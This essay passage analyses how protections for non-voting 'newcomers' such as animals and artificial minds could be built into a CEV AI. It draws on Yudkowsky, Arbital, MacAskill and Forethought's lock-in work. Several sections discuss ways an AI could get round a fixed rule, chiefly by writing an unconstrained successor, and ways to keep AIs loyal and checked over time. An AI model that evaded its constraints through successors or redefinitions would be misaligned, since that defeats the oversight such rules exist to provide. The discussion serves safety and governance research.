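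However faithfully the AI carried out the rules, it would not change whose preferences count. Newcomers who belong to no winning coalition and can't block one would remain objects of concern.

It also would not settle which decisions the protection covers. Gafni is sceptical of separate amendment rules because ordinary votes also decide budgets, appointments and emergencies, and a majority with those powers can make a higher rule ineffective. For example, artificial newcomers might have a vote that nobody could lawfully take away, while an ordinary majority decided how much computing power they received. If the majority cut that power to almost nothing, the newcomers would run too slowly to use their vote, and an AI that enforced only the voting rule would find no violation.

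## Writing protections into the initial dynamic

The builders of a CEV system would have to decide what to fix in place and how firmly. They could limit what the AI may do, which procedures may replace it, and who may change either limit.

### Limits on actions, successors and amendments

Suppose the builders limit only the AI's actions. They write in the floor from the running example, so the AI may not adopt a policy that leaves any newcomer below zero. The incumbents' extrapolated wishes favour P, but the AI refuses to drain the lake. The same wishes also favour an AI without the floor, and the initial dynamic exists partly so that humanity can choose what replaces it. The AI therefore writes the successor the incumbents want and hands over control. The successor drains the lake, although the original AI never broke its rule.

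One reply is that writing such a successor is itself an action that harms newcomers. That works if the AI can foresee P. Often, though, a new procedure would only make P possible. Suppose a successor would adopt P with probability p and Q otherwise. An AI that judged rewrites by the newcomers' average prospects would allow this one if

−50p + (1 − p) ≥ 0

so p can be as high as 1 in 51, or about 2%. After 35 rewrites at that limit, the chance that one of them has led to P is about 50%.

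To close this gap, the builders could require every successor to contain the floor and to impose the same requirement on its own successors. Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that the initial dynamic's successor would have a bill of rights without the builders requiring it, and that humanity might make those rights bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. He accepted that rights might be permanent, but he didn't think programmers should write them.

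The requirement must itself be entrenched (double entrenchment), or the seventy who want P will delete it first and the floor second. Letting the builders keep the power to change it leaves the newcomers dependent on them, but giving that power to nobody makes every mistake permanent. The rule also has to specify who counts toward any majority it requires, or incumbents could add members to reach that majority, as South Africa's government did when it enlarged the Senate to end the Cape franchise.

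The documents that AI companies write for their models mostly limit actions and leave the company free to change the limits. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, describes the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. It replaced a much shorter text from 2023, which drew its principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In early 2026 Anthropic also revised its policy on when it would hold back development for safety reasons. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution*, a newsletter on digital minds, critics thought Anthropic had put competition ahead of principle, while Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic took much of the responsibility and explained the reasons. Both changes may have been improvements, but a being that relied on either text had no protection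 if the company changed its mind.

### An enforcer outside the majority

The main argument for writing protections into an AI is that constitutional texts usually fail because the people who are supposed to enforce them don't. Louisiana's election officials wanted to keep Black people from voting, and Congress and the courts let them. An AI need not share the majority's interests, fear losing an election or get tired of an unpopular duty.

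Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long such an enforcer could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper argues that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The institution would need to do three things.

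1. It has to remember the goal. Digital copies can correct one another's errors, and copies in many places can survive a local disaster. The institution could also store a whole mind that understands the goal and can answer questions about new cases, which nobody can do with the authors of the Bible.
2. It has to keep its AIs loyal while they learn, because learning may change what they want. For an important decision, it could restart the original version, brief several copies with the evidence in different orders, and let them compare conclusions.
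3. It has to survive opponents. The paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and arm it.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests restarting the original AI to check that later AIs still respect the constitution's text. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what the US Constitution means.

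Using several copies greatly reduces random error. If each copy misjudges 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority of eleven copies will misjudge only about 0.03%. But if the text itself is wrong, all eleven will make the same mistake.

An AI that is loyal to a text also needs to know the text's purpose. If it had only the words of the South Africa Act, it might have approved the enlarged Senate, as ten of the eleven judges did. To reach the dissenter's conclusion, it would need to know what the two-thirds rule was for. A stored mind could know this, so builders who want to protect newcomers should record their purposes along with their rules.

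Nobody knows how to make an AI reliably loyal to any goal. Finnveden and colleagues accept this but think that a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could take its time. The problem isn't similarly easier for CEV, because its AI would be far more capable than a human and would have to rewrite itself. A human-level guardian might not notice what that AI was doing.

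CEV also has to keep learning about ethics. An institution that feared any change in its values could forbid its AIs to consider certain arguments or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do so. Builders could freeze only the protection and let the AI learn about everything else, but the AI might then discover that the protection was a mistake and be unable to correct it.

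In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson points out that even a power that dominated Earth would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years. That casts doubt on claims that a protection could last forever, but it gives newcomers no reason to turn one down, since even a thousand years is longer than any national constitution has lasted so far.

A more troubling reply is that the same technology could make exclusion last. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty, so it wouldn't need the technology for permanent control at the start. A minimal set of shared moral rules could become entrenched in the same way. This is a reason to settle the newcomers' position early, since the arrangement in place when enforcement becomes reliable may be very hard to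 change.

Reliable enforcement could also let incumbents and newcomers make binding promises, which they cannot do in the economists' models. MacAskill argues that two countries could build a treaty into their military and police AIs if they could inspect each other's systems.

A dispute from 2026 shows a modest form of the same idea. The US Department of War wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, and signed a contract with OpenAI after failing to agree terms with Anthropic. US law doesn't clearly forbid mass surveillance or autonomous weapons in all circumstances. An article from the University of Oxford (2026) suggests that building universally accepted protections into the AI itself would guarantee human rights better than negotiating them contract by contract. That seems right for constraining the customer, who can't easily alter the model, but it's less clear that built-in protections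 would constrain the company, which can alter it.

### The case against a bill of rights

A correspondent told Yudkowsky in 2004 that it was disturbing to think an extrapolated majority might disenfranchise everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the discomfort came from seeing CEV hold a vote on an inalienable right. But an AI can learn about such a right only from the people who believe in it. If most extrapolated people don't believe in it, building it in lets a minority rule the rest.

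Yudkowsky tests his advice to programmers by imagining that they belong to al-Qaeda. He wouldn't want them to write their own bill of rights into an AI, so he thinks he shouldn't write in his. The test works well against any long list of values. It works less well against a minimal protection, because a rule that nobody may suffer severe harm would be fairly safe even if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote it. But the rule wouldn't be safe if they counted blasphemy as severe harm to believers, so the builders would still have to define harm in a way that people with very different beliefs could accept.

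He also distrusts his own judgement. If he set down ten rights, he writes, "I would get at least three Wrong." If we read this as an independent 30% chance of error for each right, the chance that all are correct is about 3% for ten rights, 34% for three and 70% for one. This is a strong argument against a long bill of rights but a weaker one against a single narrow protection.

A related worry is that entrenched protections would let one generation veto the choices of later ones. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Many would be horrified that federal law had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. They would certainly have entrenched some terrible things, but most of those would have been powers for people who already had votes. Minimum protections for people without votes would have restrained the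 slaveholders of 1800 far more than anyone in 2000.

Finally, extrapolated humanity can add a right that the builders left out, but it may be unable to remove one that they fixed. Yudkowsky makes the same point about giving each person a separate AI that follows only that person's wishes. A collective procedure can switch to this arrangement later, but separate AIs could not switch back. This is a good reason to leave most rules out of the initial dynamic. However, the newcomers' losses may also be irreversible. If a lake has been drained, adding a right later doesn't refill it in time for the beings who lived there.

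### Deferral when the majority doesn't care

Arbital applies this reasoning to animals. It warns that including them in the extrapolation base could make an error permanent if they turn out not to matter in the way their supporters think. It argues that if people would come to care about animals after enough thought, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway, and that people who care more than others should spend some of their own influence on the matter. This works well if extrapolated humanity is kind, but it may not protect animals if a majority knows all the facts and still doesn't care.

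Consider the danger of a permanent error. Let p be the chance that newcomers matter as much as incumbents, and suppose that otherwise they don't matter at all. If they don't, the floor wastes 90 units by replacing P with Q. If they do, P is worse than Q by 420. Let r be the chance that, if newcomers do matter, extrapolated incumbents will choose Q without being forced to. The floor is the better bet when

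420p(1 − r) > 90(1 − p)

Much of the disagreement over deferral is about r. With r = 0.9, the floor is worth including only if p is above 0.68, so anyone who trusts extrapolation that much has a good case for leaving it out. With an indifferent majority (r = 0), p only has to be above about 0.18.

Whether good reasons will persuade our extrapolated selves also depends on whose selves they are. According to Arbital, when a person calls something right, they mean what their own extrapolated volition would want. But CEV follows what most people's volitions agree on. If one person's extrapolated self would protect newcomers and the majority's wouldn't, the theory implies that the AI will do something wrong by that person's standards. The majority's disagreement doesn't show that the person was mistaken. Arbital allows for this possibility when it discusses a selfish majority, and it proposes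 the contributors' check for that case.

Using influence to protect newcomers works best when few people gain from hurting them. Suppose instead that 20 incumbents care about newcomers, 70 don't, and people can transfer units to one another. Moving from P to Q takes one unit from each of the 70. To compensate them, the 20 must each give up 3.5 units, which leaves each of the 20 at −2.5 while the 70 stay at +2. If only two of the 90 care, each must give up 44 units. Each supporter must give up more when there are fewer supporters, so newcomers are least likely to get protection where they need it most.

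Arbital defends the arrangement as fair between humans, because the programmers have no special reason to listen to a vegan over somebody who disagrees, and neither should get an advantage. That is reasonable if protecting animals is like any other preference about the world. A supporter of animal rights will reply that the animals have a claim of their own, and that nobody else should have to give something up to secure it.

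### How narrow the base should be

Babies, uncontacted tribes and some cryonics patients can't support or oppose an AI project either, yet Arbital would include them. It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems especially callous, they will be present in the future, their relatives might object, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons apply about as well to animals, so the case for including babies but not chimpanzees depends mostly on the relatives and on simplicity.

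A simple boundary has practical value because people who might otherwise race to build an AI that serves only themselves could agree to give every living human equal weight. A fight over whom to include could be worse for everyone, including animals. But a commenter on the Arbital page doubts that this boundary is so obvious. Others could argue for including all creatures, all humans who have ever lived, or future generations, or for weighting people by the power they already have. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of most researchers, investors and regulators, who could obstruct the agreement.

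The argument for deferral can also support a much smaller base. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, proposes starting with a small group of distinguished people, such as Nobel Prize winners in fields other than peace. It argues that scanning their brains would be far easier than scanning seven billion, that their wishes would probably conflict less, and that they might later choose to include everybody. A commenter replied that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to supply anyway.

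Most people would object that the laureates might never widen the base. Humanity, likewise, might never widen it to include animals. Arbital concedes that the danger of a permanent error, taken alone, would equally justify a project's contributors in extrapolating only themselves. So its case for stopping at living humans rests on the point that animals can't obstruct the project or resent it, which doesn't show that they can safely wait.

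### Moret's alternative

Moret would avoid the wait by including every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience in the base from the start, since uncertainty about whether a being can suffer is a poor reason to ignore it. The AI would extrapolate a hen's wishes as it would a human's, and count them. Moret's main aim is to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, for example in digital minds that a human-only CEV might create for research or entertainment. Once such minds existed, their wish for the suffering to end would enter the base directly.

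New beings would join the base only when they came into existence. If the AI counted in advance the wishes of everyone its actions would create, it could score highly by producing enormous numbers of easily satisfied minds. Under Moret's rule, those already in the base decide whom to create, knowing that the new minds will then count too.

Under this proposal, newcomers would no longer depend on an admission vote. That is a large gain, but it wouldn't by itself protect them from P. In the running example, ten newcomers with full weight are safe if the AI adds up gains and losses, but not if it counts the people on each side. A single newcomer isn't safe under either method. Moret expects the victims' wishes to prevail because extreme suffering produces extremely strong wishes and there would be a great many victims. A small group with large but not extreme losses would still need a floor.

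Another weakness of Moret's rule is that it takes effect after the victims exist. A digital mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would experience more than eleven days in a second, so even a quick response could come late. A rule against creating such minds in misery would apply sooner.

It's also unclear whose wishes the AI would be following. Arbital warns that extrapolated animals might want to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Moret fairly answers this example by saying that the victims would count too and would object more strongly. A deeper problem is how to make a squirrel's mind wiser without replacing it. Yudkowsky raises this problem for human infants. A six-month-old doesn't know it is supposed to grow into an adult, so extrapolating from the infant alone might produce a result its parents would find appalling. The AI would have to choose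 how the squirrel's mind develops, and that choice might largely determine what the squirrel came to want.

Entomologists estimate that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or roughly 2.5 million for each person. If ants have a non-negligible chance of sentience and every being gets equal weight, humans would have almost no say. Weighting each being by its probability of sentience would help, but even at a probability of one in a thousand, ants would outweigh humans by 2,500 to one. Moret could give smaller weights to simpler minds, but humans would be the first to set those weights.

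Moret doesn't claim that people should attempt this proposal in all circumstances. An AI that valued digital minds might create huge numbers of them and misread their suffering. An error that reversed the AI's goal would be especially bad if the goal had been to satisfy every sentient being. And people who preferred a human-only CEV might react so strongly that animals ended up worse off. A floor carries less of the first risk, because it gives the AI no reason to create new minds.

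### Redefinition

A protection's meaning can change even if its wording is fixed. Incumbents who couldn't repeal a floor for "sentient" beings might redefine sentience to exclude artificial minds. CEV is particularly vulnerable to this because it is meant to interpret people's wishes as they would want them interpreted. If the builders let the same process interpret the floor, the incumbents' wishes will shape the rule that restrains them.

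The incumbents could also keep the definitions and change the newcomers. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences designers can choose. If harm means frustrating a being's preferences, incumbents could build minds that are content to be deleted whenever somebody needs the computers they run on, and then delete them without breaking any rule.

The best repair is probably to require that any narrowing of a term have the consent of those who would lose protection. Incumbents could then no longer redefine "sentient" on their own. But if a group can consent, its designers may have made sure that it would. The rule could count only the consent of beings whose preferences the incumbents didn't choose, but that might exclude every artificial mind. Hens can't consent, so they would need a guardian, with all the familiar problems of guardianship. Newcomers could also refuse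 to let a plainly wrong definition be corrected until they got something in return.

A stored copy of the original interpreter could decide disputes instead, and nobody would have to consent. But its knowledge would stay fixed along with its loyalty. If it believed in good faith that crabs feel nothing, it would go on excluding them after the evidence had changed. Letting it learn could prevent this, but its loyalty could then drift.

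### Harm that the rule doesn't name

Madison's objection to incomplete lists applies even more strongly to kinds of mind that don't exist yet. A minimum protection against killing and injury, for example, wouldn't stop a majority from isolating artificial minds from one another or deleting their memories.

The builders could make a general standard of severe harm less vague by attaching a list of examples. Later procedures could add examples, such as harms specific to new kinds of mind, but could never remove any.

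If people can strengthen protections but never weaken them, mistakes accumulate. Suppose people ban pausing artificial minds because they believe a pause feels like death, and later learn that the minds feel nothing when paused. They would have to keep the ban even if it prevented urgent repairs. Enough rules like this would give incumbents a respectable reason to want the whole system abolished. Letting people replace a rule with another that protects the same beings at least as well would partly solve the problem, but somebody would have to judge whether the new rule does so.

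Newcomers who can act for themselves might do better with legal powers than with a longer list of protections. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that basic private-law rights for AI systems, such as the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs, are a precondition for any further law about them. An AI system that owned its computers could object to losing them without showing that this kind of harm was on a list. These rights carry the risk of a takeover, and a right to make contracts would be of very little use to animals such as hens.

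### New voters

Protections that depend on numbers are easy to weaken if somebody can create new members. Suppose repealing the floor requires the consent of a majority of newcomers, and all ten existing newcomers would refuse. The incumbents could create eleven more who were designed to agree, and win the vote by 11 to 10. The new members might agree even though they too would suffer under P, if their designers had made them willing to bear it. Moret's proposal is vulnerable to the same tactic, because it relies on those already in the base not to create minds for bad purposes, and here the majority would have bad purposes.

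The best protection against dilution is one that belongs to each individual. If the AI may not inflict severe harm on any newcomer without that newcomer's consent, eleven compliant newcomers can't give up the lake for the other ten. But a single refusal can then block a change that nearly everyone would welcome. Limiting the veto to cases of severe harm makes this rarer, though in a population of billions a large project may well hurt somebody severely.

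For decisions that do require a vote, the rules could require creators to share their voting weight with the minds they create. An incumbent who made eleven voters would then control no more votes than before. This would also keep newcomers from outvoting incumbents by multiplying, which is the incumbents' main fear. But it would make political standing something like an inheritance. If one person created a million minds, each would have about a millionth of a vote, even though it might have as much at stake as its creator.

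### Beings who are never admitted

The more an entrenched protection gives newcomers once they are admitted, the more reason selfish incumbents have to admit nobody. They could exclude artificial minds from the protected class indefinitely without breaking a rule. The solution is to guarantee minimum protections, including protection from torture, to all beings who might be sentient, admitted or not. Admission would still decide whether they could vote.

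A floor set at the status quo doesn't protect beings who don't exist yet. A mind created in misery was never better off, so its creator hasn't pushed it below any earlier level. For them, the floor has to be an absolute standard, such as a life that is good for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about where to set that standard, and a strict one might rule out creating some beings who would be glad to be alive.

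The floor also needs a threshold for sentience. One option is to multiply the chance that a being is sentient by the loss it would suffer under a policy, and to forbid the policy if the result is above 10. A loss of 50 would then trigger the protection for any being with more than a 20% chance of sentience. At a 1% chance, the loss would have to exceed 1,000. This would let builders put up a house on an anthill but stop them from treating a probable person as a tool. But incumbents would have a reason to keep their estimates of sentience low, so the estimates would need as much protection as the floor.

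Covering everyone could also invite abuse. Someone who wanted to stop a rival's project could fill the site with minds that would suffer if the project went ahead. The AI could require whoever created the minds to rehouse them, but if the creator had disappeared or had no resources left, somebody else would have to pay or the project would have to stop.

### The builders' own mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the builders were roughly right about what matters. Arbital suggests that the ancient Greeks would have written the value of a glorious death in battle into a superintelligence. People today may have blind spots just as large. A builder might forbid farming because they thought plants could suffer, or deny minimum protections to the beings who most needed them because they thought no machine could suffer.

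The builders could limit the damage by fixing a protection for a hundred years and letting it lapse unless the extrapolated volition renewed it. But renewal would depend on the incumbents, and the protection would lapse when they stopped caring about it. Even with a 90% chance of renewal each time, the protection would more likely than not have lapsed by the seventh renewal date.

Reversing the default would be safer. The protection would stay in force until humanity's extrapolated volition proposed a replacement that the protected newcomers preferred, or would prefer according to an extrapolation of their wishes. Later minds could then correct rules that fail the newcomers, but not rules that are too generous to them, because the newcomers would have no reason to agree. To keep overly generous rules from lasting forever, the builders could put an expiry date on everything except the protection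 against severe harm.

Builders might also protect a group in a way that kept it subordinate. Athenian law punished outrages against slaves as well as free people, but it left them slaves. An AI that spent a million years enforcing a careful code for the treatment of slaves would also preserve slavery for that time. A floor for newcomers should therefore state that nothing in it prevents them from gaining a full vote. The newcomers would lose nothing by this, but some incumbents might reject the floor because they had hoped it would replace a full vote.
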